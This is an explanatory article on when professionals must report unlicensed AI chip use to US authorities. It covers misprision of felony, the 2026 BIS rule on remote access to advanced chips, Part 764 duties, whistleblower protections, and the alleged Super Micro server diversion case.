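# When professionals must report unlicensed or dangerous AI computing to the authorities

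## What a duty to report is, and what counts as unlicensed computing

A duty to report is a legal or professional requirement to tell an authority what one knows, with a penalty for silence. Doctors and teachers have such duties on some subjects, but most people have hardly any. The question arises in the AI industry because the United States restricts who may have the most powerful AI chips, so people who install, sell or rent out those chips may discover that somebody has broken the law. Researchers who build AI systems may also discover that a system is dangerous, even when nobody has broken a law. What these people must report depends on how the law defines the duty and the term "unlicensed", and both definitions are narrower than one might guess.

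### Required, free, protected or paid

Suppose an engineer at a data centre discovers that a customer is using chips it is not legally allowed to use. The law can require her to report this, so that she risks a penalty if she doesn't. It can leave the choice to her, so that she breaks no law either way. It can protect her if she reports, by forbidding her employer to dismiss or demote her for it. Or it can pay her for reporting, for instance with a share of any fine that results.

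A law creates a duty to report only if it requires people to report. Whistleblower laws mostly protect or pay whistleblowers, who are people, usually insiders, who report an organisation's wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An engineer who says nothing does not break these laws.

An employment contract can take away much of an employee's freedom to report. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (a law-review article from about 2019, reposted in 2026) gives the example of Christopher Wylie, one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Wylie revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles.

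Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, sets out what such a law has to decide. Most existing laws cover an organisation's employees, and it is an open question whether AI laws should also cover contractors, who would need extra reporting channels. Protection also depends on what the whistleblower reports and through which channel. Many existing laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. The California report gives the example of a developer that releases a model without following its published safety policy. This may be risky but legal, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most of the large models.

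The four positions can occur in almost any combination. A person who must report but has no protection risks punishment from the state for failing to report and from their employer for reporting.

### The five parts of a duty

A duty to report must specify who has to report, what triggers the duty, who receives the report, how soon it is due and what the penalty is for not reporting. A Massachusetts statute of 1983, *Reports of crimes to law enforcement officials* in the Bad Samaritan Laws Database, covers all of this in two sentences. Anyone at the scene of a crime who knows that another person is the victim of murder, manslaughter, rape or armed robbery must report it to an appropriate law enforcement official as soon as reasonably practicable. The fine for not reporting is $500 to $2,500. The statute excuses people who could not report without danger to themselves or others.

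Changing any one part of the duty can change its effect substantially. If the duty falls on the firm, an employee who notices something may have no personal duty to report it to the authorities. If the duty begins only when harm occurs, nobody has to report until someone has been hurt. Requiring reports on suspicion means the regulator will receive many that are unfounded.

Even "knowledge" can mean several things. In Massachusetts, the duty to report depends on what the witness knows, while in California it depends on what the witness reasonably believes, under a statute that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Duty to Rescue/Report Statutes* lists alongside similar state laws. US export law defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*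 (2026) explains. A sales manager with strong signs that a buyer is a front for someone else therefore "knows" it, even without proof. In export law, this knowledge helps determine whether the sale needs a licence, but it does not by itself oblige the manager to report to the regulator.

### What silence costs under US law

In the United States, a bystander may generally stay silent. According to *§ 9.06 Omissions*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, with few exceptions nobody has a criminal-law duty to prevent harm to another person, even when acting would carry no risk and the other person may die. The standard example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, after which the authorities prosecuted none of her neighbours. The Massachusetts statute is one of the exceptions, but none of the violent crimes it lists resembles the misuse of a chip.

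The federal offence of misprision of felony, which has been in US law since 1790, looks much wider. The United States Code's *Misprision of felony* (2011) applies to anyone who, "having knowledge of the actual commission of a felony", "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known the same" to a judge or other federal authority. The word "and" means that the offence requires concealment as well as silence, so it does not create a general duty to report federal crimes. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine, or both.

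The federal appeals court for the western states makes the point in its model instruction for juries, the Ninth Circuit's *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)*, which it revised in March 2026. Prosecutors must prove that:

- someone committed a federal felony;
- the defendant knew of it;
- the defendant knew that the conduct was a federal felony;
- the defendant failed to notify a federal authority as soon as possible;
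- the defendant did some affirmative act to conceal the crime.

"Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime," the instruction adds.

The leading recent case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), which arose from a 2016 hack of Uber. Hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber's storage while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, did not tell the FTC. He and his staff tracked the hackers down, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as authorised research. A jury convicted Sullivan of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions. Sullivan had argued that the agreement made the hackers' access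 lawful after the fact, so there was no felony to report. The court held that access is authorised or unauthorised when it happens, and that a later contract cannot change that. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

The prosecution proved that Sullivan knew the hack was a felony by showing that he was a former federal prosecutor who had worked on a case under the same hacking statute. Few data-centre engineers who find unlicensed chips could say with confidence which breaches of the export rules are felonies, and the charge fails without that knowledge.

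Sullivan said that he personally had no duty to disclose anything to the FTC. The court did not decide whether that would have been a defence to the obstruction charge, because Uber admittedly did have a duty, and a person who wilfully causes a company to breach its duty can be guilty even if he doesn't owe that duty himself. So when the law requires a firm to report, an employee who suppresses the report runs a much greater legal risk than a colleague who knew and did nothing.

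One case leaves open whether silence weighs more heavily against a person whose job already carries a duty to report. A Puerto Rico police officer asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and much of New England, to undo his guilty plea to misprision. He had given the Drug Enforcement Administration an accurate anonymous tip about a drug crime in which he was involved, and then refused to say more. Prosecutors relied partly on his duty as a police officer to disclose crimes. The judges called his argument that misprision requires an act of concealment a serious one and noted that many circuits accept it, but they let the plea stand without deciding the question. The case is weak authority because any guilty plea is hard to overturn on appeal.

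Prosecutors seldom use the statute. TRAC's *Misprision of felony*, a page of federal court statistics, lists one prosecution under it for October 2025. An engineer who learns of an illegal chip rental almost certainly does not commit the offence by staying silent, but may well commit it by altering the customer's record to hide who is renting.

### Why governments regulate computing power

Developers train large AI models by running thousands of specialised chips together, often for months. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual citation for treating this quantity as a point of control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) restates the case as three properties of computing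 power. It is detectable, because a big training run needs a physical site and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a buyer. And it is quantifiable in a way that data and algorithms are not, because the number of operations can serve as a rough measure of how capable a model will be.

There are also few parties to watch. Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A rule with a high threshold therefore exempts nearly everyone else.

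Much of the evidence already exists because cloud companies, which rent out computing power, use it for billing. They record how many chips a customer uses, of what type, for how long, and with how much power and network traffic. Ansari describes software that can use such signals to tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Each cloud company also sees only its own machines, so it may miss the full size of a job split among several providers, and it has no record of what a developer runs in its own data centre.

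A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth of the computing power they needed the year before to train an equally capable model. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take fewer than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> would miss it.

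Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power they use. None has built an independent technical way to check those figures. Until one exists, a regulator who doubts a declared number depends heavily on the people who ran the machines.

### What needs a licence today

Existing licences mostly cover exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, needs a licence even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere.

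The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants some licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. One condition in the rule's Federal Register text is that the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Chips can therefore be shipped under a licence and later used in a way that breaks its terms.

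For years, remote use was the weak point in these controls. A company that rents chips in someone else's data centre receives no hardware, and BIS had advised that the export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A November 2026 rule changed that for large amounts of computing power supplied to companies from China and other listed countries.

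Training a large model, by contrast, does not in itself require a licence in the EU, the US or Britain. Ansari's survey covers only these three, so it cannot rule out a permit requirement elsewhere. The EU attaches extra obligations to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report their largest runs, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with the companies. Permits remain an idea for future law, and Belfield's own proposal would require companies only to notify the government before a frontier run.

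"Unlicensed computing" therefore means, for now, supplying or using chips, or computing power rented from them, without a legally required export licence. A company that trains an alarming model on chips it bought lawfully in Texas has not done unlicensed computing. An employee who wants to report that model has to rely on some other law, and may not be protected by the many whistleblower laws that cover only reports of illegal conduct.

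### Who is likely to know

Data-centre engineers can see how many chips a customer uses, whether those chips run at full capacity for weeks, and sometimes whether hardware has gone missing from a rack. They may not know who ultimately owns the customer. Cloud sales and compliance staff have the contract and identity checks but often know little about what the customer is computing.

Chip distributors deal with the buyer before any of this begins, and the new export rule gives them more information to review. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

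Researchers in AI laboratories know how large a training run was and what the safety tests found, so they are the most likely to learn of a danger unrelated to licensing. Auditors come in later, from outside, and may be the only people who compare the ownership records, rental contracts and chip-hours. A colleague who is only uneasy would often need that comparison to know that something was wrong.

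## The US licence rule for AI chips and rented computing power

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States may need an American licence to rent out chips that it already owns. BIS created the requirement in an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing chip restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

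National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened limits on chip exports to China in the early 2020s. Data centres in those countries rented the computing power to Chinese companies.

The new rule applies to the firms that sell, own or operate the chips. Part 764, a much older part of the same regulations, governs what an employee who discovers a breach must do. It makes reporting voluntary for nearly everyone who has not already made statements to the government.

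### Who needs a licence

The new provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, covers three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or its use within a single foreign country. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip, or a server that contains one, needs a licence if they know that the chip is going to a data centre that gives, or will give, a restricted company access to a large amount of computing power.

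A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo. The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Afghanistan and Zimbabwe, but the main target is China.

National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, because the chips have not left the country. Under this rule alone, a Shanghai company could rent ten thousand chips in Virginia without a licence.

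A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 of what BIS calls aggregate total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 times 8 is 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a restricted company can use 757 H100s without triggering the requirement, and the 758th takes it over the threshold. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them are enough, as National Law Review calculates:

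| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, for which 12,000,000 TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A developer who achieved 40 percent of that peak would complete about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in ninety days, and would need more than a year to reach the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU's extra obligations begin. The threshold is also less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that each customer could have received per year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide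 chip licensing that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded.

BIS adds together the computing power a customer uses across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between such sites. If a company in Beijing uses 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is 12,665,600 TPP and the operator needs a licence.

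Using a reseller doesn't avoid the rule either, because it covers indirect access by a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers computing power provided "for" a restricted company. That could include a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, or trains one itself and supplies it to that company. On its face, the rule would cover a French developer that rents 800 H100s in Thailand and licenses the resulting model to a client in Beijing. The operator could hardly discover the link to Beijing from its own records.

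The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence beforehand. According to WilmerHale, this applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even a data centre operator that had no part in importing them, and American-owned operators are not exempt. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient that such a change will need authorisation.

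BIS reviews applications case by case. The one notable exclusion covers computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products for an online shop. A system that also generates text, images or code does not qualify.

### What counts as knowing

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a chip seller who has suspicions cannot escape the licence requirement by not asking questions.

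Under the new rule, chip sellers keep records of a data centre's customer checks as evidence that they did not know of a prohibited use. The checks must also cover indirect ownership and control, so that a restricted company cannot get access through a spin-off. If a red flag is left unresolved, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. BIS can therefore treat a supplier as knowing something that neither it nor the data centre has found out, because the data centre never asked its customers who owns them.

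This presumption applies to suppliers, not to a technician who notices something odd in a server hall. Whether she has "knowledge" depends on the general definition. The arrangements that Katten says should worry an operator give some idea of the evidence that matters: a large cluster reserved for one customer, an opaque reseller or broker, an affiliate under Chinese control, or capacity that adds up across linked sites. One of these alone proves little, since many lawful customers reserve large clusters. A reseller that won't name its customer, combined with user accounts registered to a Shanghai company, comes much closer to showing a high probability.

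### Monthly reports and the ninety days

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Shipments to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, but the supplier must report each one to BIS. According to National Law Review, the reports contain the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They are due on the first business day of the following month.

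These reports are mandatory, because Part 764 makes it a violation to ignore a reporting requirement. But the duty falls on the supplier and covers lawful shipments. A supplier must tell BIS each month about the chips it has properly delivered to an American company in Malaysia, yet no comparable deadline applies if it later hears that some of them have gone to Shenzhen. It would have to act if the news made an earlier statement to BIS untrue.

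Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this period applies only to services that were running before publication, so a rental that began in December does not qualify.

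The consequence of missing the deadline is vague. Operators who continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. Katten also found that the regulation is inconsistent with its preamble, the explanatory text that BIS published with it. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the preamble gives their operators only the ninety days.

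### What Part 764 requires after a violation

Part 764 applies to everything covered by the export regulations, from machine tools to AI chips. BIS's *Part 764*, in its December 2025 text, says that a person who learns that a violation has occurred or may occur "may notify" the Office of Export Enforcement, the agency's investigators. It warns that unreported violations can harm US interests but states that this provision is not a reporting requirement, so an engineer who learns of an unlicensed rental and says nothing does not violate it.

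BIS does sometimes require people to report illegal exports they discover. Some American equipment had reached Libya illegally before the United States lifted its comprehensive embargo in April 2004. Under section 764.7, anyone who services certain equipment of this kind must send investigators all the material facts they know about how it reached Libya, within ninety days of starting work on it. Part 764 contains no equivalent duty for AI chips.

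Continuing to work with the chips is riskier than staying silent. Section 764.2(e) forbids anyone to buy, store, use, sell, transfer, transport, finance "or otherwise service" an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Someone who maintains a rack of chips without knowing that they are there illegally does not violate this section, but continuing the same maintenance after finding out may be a violation.

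Knowing about a violation does not by itself oblige anyone to report it, but a person who wants to keep handling chips involved in one must tell BIS and get permission. Anyone may notify the head of the Office of Export Enforcement of a violation and ask permission for activities that section 764.2(e) would otherwise forbid. If BIS agrees, those activities are lawful from then on, but the permission does not excuse anyone's earlier violations. Sending an illegally exported chip back to the United States requires only a notice.

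Section 764.2(g) creates a duty to notify BIS, but only for people who have already made statements to it. The section forbids making false statements to BIS or concealing material facts from it, for instance in a licence application or during an investigation. It also treats every statement as continuing in effect, so whoever made the statement must notify BIS in writing of any change in a material fact. They must do this immediately on receiving information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to know that the fact has changed or may change. This is a lower standard than knowledge in export law, because it depends on what a prudent person would conclude from the information.

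Firms have a further incentive to report their own suspected violations to BIS. Under section 764.5, such a report, called a voluntary self-disclosure, can reduce the penalty. A firm that uncovers a significant apparent violation of its own and chooses not to disclose it risks a heavier penalty if BIS finds out. Staying silent is a separate violation only if some other rule required disclosure.

BIS counts a self-disclosure as the firm's only if the person who made it had the full knowledge and authorisation of senior management, so an engineer who writes to BIS on her own earns her employer no credit. Her report may also prevent the firm from getting credit for a later disclosure, because a self-disclosure counts only if it arrives before the government has learned substantially the same thing from another source and begun an inquiry. A firm that hears one of its engineers is considering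 writing to BIS therefore has good reason to write first. It should notify BIS as soon as possible after discovering the violation, and then has 180 days to deliver a full account.

A person who wilfully violates the export rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps them, for each violation, at $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a person or firm from dealing in controlled items, which could put a data centre that depends on American chips out of business.

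### The dispute over earlier rentals

With the new rule, BIS has told firms that violated an older provision to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, though some may have thought their conduct lawful. Since November 2023, that provision, section 744.23(a)(3), has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. Companies could read this as covering only chips that a Chinese-owned company would itself receive. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS maintains that the provision was never limited in this way. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now takes it to cover chips for someone else's data centre as well, if the Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

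If BIS is right, some data centres in south-east Asia that filled up with a single Chinese tenant in 2024 may have been running on illegally exported chips. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban on such rentals retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Much in the agency's record supports these objections. BIS advised in a 2009 opinion that the export rules did not cover rented computing power, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes from those opinions that US export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has not become law, to gain power over cloud access, which it would not have needed if it already had that power.

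The agency's position is stronger than this suggests. The 2009 opinion addressed whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use its computers. The 2023 provision covers the earlier step of shipping the chips to the data centre, which is certainly an export. The word "for" is also broader than "to". It would be natural to say that a seller shipped a thousand chips to Malaysia for a Chinese company if everyone involved knew that the company would be the only user. Crowell & Moring reported that BIS also confirmed in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement remained in force. However, that guidance concerned the overseas subsidiaries of restricted companies, not customers who rent computing power.

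The 50 percent test is harder to defend. The wording that Holland & Knight quotes from the regulation contains no percentage, so a supplier in 2024 probably could not have known that the threshold was 50 percent.

A firm that discloses such a rental gives BIS evidence of conduct that a court might not consider a violation, but staying silent may count against the firm if a court later agrees with BIS. Katten advises such firms to speak to a lawyer before disclosing. BIS recommends that a firm review the five years before its self-disclosure, which would cover the whole period since November 2023.

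The dispute is mostly reassuring for an individual engineer. Section 764.2(e) requires knowledge that a violation has occurred, and the government would struggle to prove that an engineer knew a 2024 rental was a violation when specialist lawyers disagree about whether it was. That defence does not extend to a new rental that breaks section 744.24.

### An engineer in Malaysia

Suppose an engineer at a Malaysian data centre looks after 1,500 H100s that an intermediary has rented since the beginning of December 2026. She works out from support requests and user accounts that the real user is a company headquartered in Shanghai, and a colleague in sales tells her that nobody has obtained a licence.

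At 15,832 TPP each, the chips total 23,748,000 TPP, almost twice the threshold. The intermediary makes no difference, and the ninety days do not apply because the service began after publication. If the Shanghai company also accounts for more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS could invoke the older provision as well.

Whether her employer has broken the law depends on what it knew when the rental began. If the intermediary lied convincingly about its customer, the data centre may have lacked the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. Once she tells her managers, it can't plead ignorance about what it does afterwards, although it is less clear whether continuing the service would count as a new transfer or as part of the old one. According to Legal 500, the rule imposes a continuing duty to monitor, so a party who later learns of such a use may have to notify BIS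 and seek authorisation. If that is correct, the discovery could create something close to a duty to report, but that duty would fall on the businesses that handle the chips, not on her.

Her own duties are fewer. She need not tell BIS, investigate further or find out who signed the contract. She may tell BIS, and Part 764 does not require her employer's permission. But Part 764 does not release her from confidentiality under her contract or Malaysian law, so she should be careful about copying customer records. A later section discusses the moral question of whether she ought to report when the law does not require it.

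She must stop any work on those chips that section 764.2(e) forbids. She plainly cannot sell them, move them to another site, arrange the next rental or help to disguise the customer. Helping to disguise the customer would also add concealment or evasion to the violation.

Whether the prohibition covers routine maintenance is less clear. It ends with the words "or otherwise service", and Part 764 does not define "service". In ordinary English, replacing a failed fan in a server is servicing it. The Libya provision supports this reading, because it applies the same prohibition to equipment that had already been installed. But the words come at the end of a list of mostly commercial acts, such as buying, selling and financing. A court might therefore read them as covering people who deal in the item, but not an employee who keeps a cooling system running for the whole building. That argument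 becomes weaker the closer her work is to those particular chips. She would be wise to assume that repairing the 1,500 H100s is forbidden and that looking after the building's power supply probably is not.

She could also ask BIS for permission to continue, but the procedure is written for companies. The request must be on letterhead and describe the violation, the chips, their value and everyone whose activities the permission would cover. An engineer without access to the contracts probably could not complete it, so her realistic options are to stop or to persuade her employer to apply. If her manager orders her to resume work before anyone has permission, she risks committing a violation if she obeys and being dismissed if she refuses.

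Slightly different facts could change the result. With 700 H100s, the rental would total 11,082,400 TPP and would need no licence under section 744.24. It would need one if the same customer had another 58 at a linked site across the border. An engineer at one site may be unable to see the other, which is one reason to ask the compliance department before concluding anything. Another is that the compliance department may have a licence that the sales department has never heard of.

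### The officer who signed

In November, the data centre's compliance officer signed a statement, which the company sent to BIS, that it served no customer under Chinese ownership or control. When the engineer brings him her evidence, the prohibition on servicing or transferring the chips applies to him as it does to her. His statement is still in effect, so if the Shanghai company became a customer in December, a material fact has changed and he must notify BIS in writing immediately. Even if he stops work, staying silent would itself be a violation. The 180-day deadline does not give him more time, because it applies to the full account of a voluntary self-disclosure.

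His position is less certain if the Shanghai company was already there when he signed. The duty to correct refers to a "change" of a material fact, and in that case only his information has changed. He would still be unwise to rely on this distinction, because he now knows that the regulator has a false statement with his signature, and leaving it uncorrected during an investigation would look very much like concealment.

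He may also have made the statement to the chip supplier rather than to BIS. Section 764.2(g) covers false statements made to the agency indirectly, through another person, and suppliers now collect customer checks so that they can show them to BIS. An officer who fills in a supplier's questionnaire should probably assume that the duty to correct applies to his answers. A statement he signed for the company is arguably his own, the company's or both, though "every person who has made" a statement is wide enough to include both.

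Once the engineer has told him about the rental, BIS should hear of it from him, because he is legally required to report it. If he does nothing, she is still free to write to BIS herself.

### How far US law reaches, and who is protected

All this assumes that American law binds people in Malaysia who may never have visited the United States. BIS bases its claim on the chips themselves. Those of American origin, and many that foreign factories make with American technology, remain subject to the export regulations wherever they go, and Part 764 describes its prohibition on servicing such items as covering non-US third parties. Governments have long argued about controls of this kind, but the new rule is more open to challenge than most because it regulates what a foreign company does with chips it already owns. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for every part of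 the rule.

BIS can enforce its rules abroad without arresting anyone, for example by cutting a data centre off from American chips. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also describes measures BIS may take against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions. Malaysia therefore has its own reason to care about evasion. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineer is in practice unlikely to be prosecuted in an American court as long as she stays at home and does nothing to help the scheme, but her employer has much more to lose.

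Her job is less secure, because Part 764 lets her report but does not forbid her employer from dismissing her for it. A bill to change this, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has passed the Senate and gone to the House. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would forbid employers from dismissing, harassing or discriminating against employees who lawfully report export violations, and would pay some informants. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) covers another bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors of AI companies and was still pending in early November.

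For now, a person who reports an export violation has to rely on general whistleblower programmes and laws. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, recommends a Justice Department programme that takes reports from private-sector employees and promises confidentiality. Confidentiality helps, but if only three people at the data centre could have seen the user accounts, the employer may still work out who made the report. An engineer in the United States may have better protection under state law. California, for example, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report suspected breaches of federal law to a government agency. The engineer in Malaysia would have difficulty using any of these laws, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has indicated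 otherwise. She would have to ask a Malaysian court to protect her for reporting a breach of American rules to a US agency.

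## Chip smuggling: bills to make companies report and to pay informants

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. All three had worked for or with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Many other people handled the orders, shipments and audits, but few if any of them had a legal duty to tell the government what they saw, because Part 764 generally makes reporting voluntary. Two bills in Congress address this gap. The Chip Security Act could make companies report chips that may have been diverted, and the Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay and protect individuals who come forward.

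### The Super Micro case

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account of an alleged scheme to send Super Micro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for a company in south-east Asia, called Company-1 in the court papers, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro delivered the servers, often through Taiwan, and Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks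 of April and May 2025. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had an export licence.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

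For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly stocked a warehouse with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. It displayed some of the same dummies again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the inspection by using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes.

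Company-1 was too large a customer to escape notice inside Super Micro. Fortune (2026) reported that it became one of the company's top 15 buyers, and The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) puts its share of revenue from 2024 to 2025 at 5%. Sales and finance staff must have known how much it was buying, though not necessarily where the servers went. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes the Justice Department's claim that the defendants used encrypted messages to work out their answers to questions about the purchases, which implies that somebody had asked.

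Most of these people probably saw only part of the scheme. A warehouse worker who packed servers into plain boxes may not have known that the servers needed a licence. A compliance officer knew that they did, but had what appeared to be genuine leases and a warehouse full of genuine machines. The friendly auditor, if prosecutors are right about him, was better placed than either to recognise the scheme.

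How much other employees knew is in dispute. A former employee quoted in a shareholders' lawsuit says a senior sales executive had to leave after emailing Nvidia about chips whose serial numbers matched diverted ones. The company says she left voluntarily and did not decide how customers received Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew*. No court has ruled on the claim.

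Bob Luong, a former strategy director at Super Micro, alleges that the company retaliated against him and finally dismissed him for reporting what he believed to be accounting violations (Gerut, 2024). His complaint has nothing to do with exports, but it would have been a discouraging precedent for any colleague considering whether to write to BIS.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how investigators first learned of the scheme. It thanked the FBI and BIS and mentioned no informant, so it is unclear from this case whether a paid tip would have exposed the scheme sooner. At least one opportunity was missed in 2024, when a board member reviewed 11 export transactions after the accounting firm EY resigned in the middle of its audit. The board member found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears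 CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged smuggling was already under way.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

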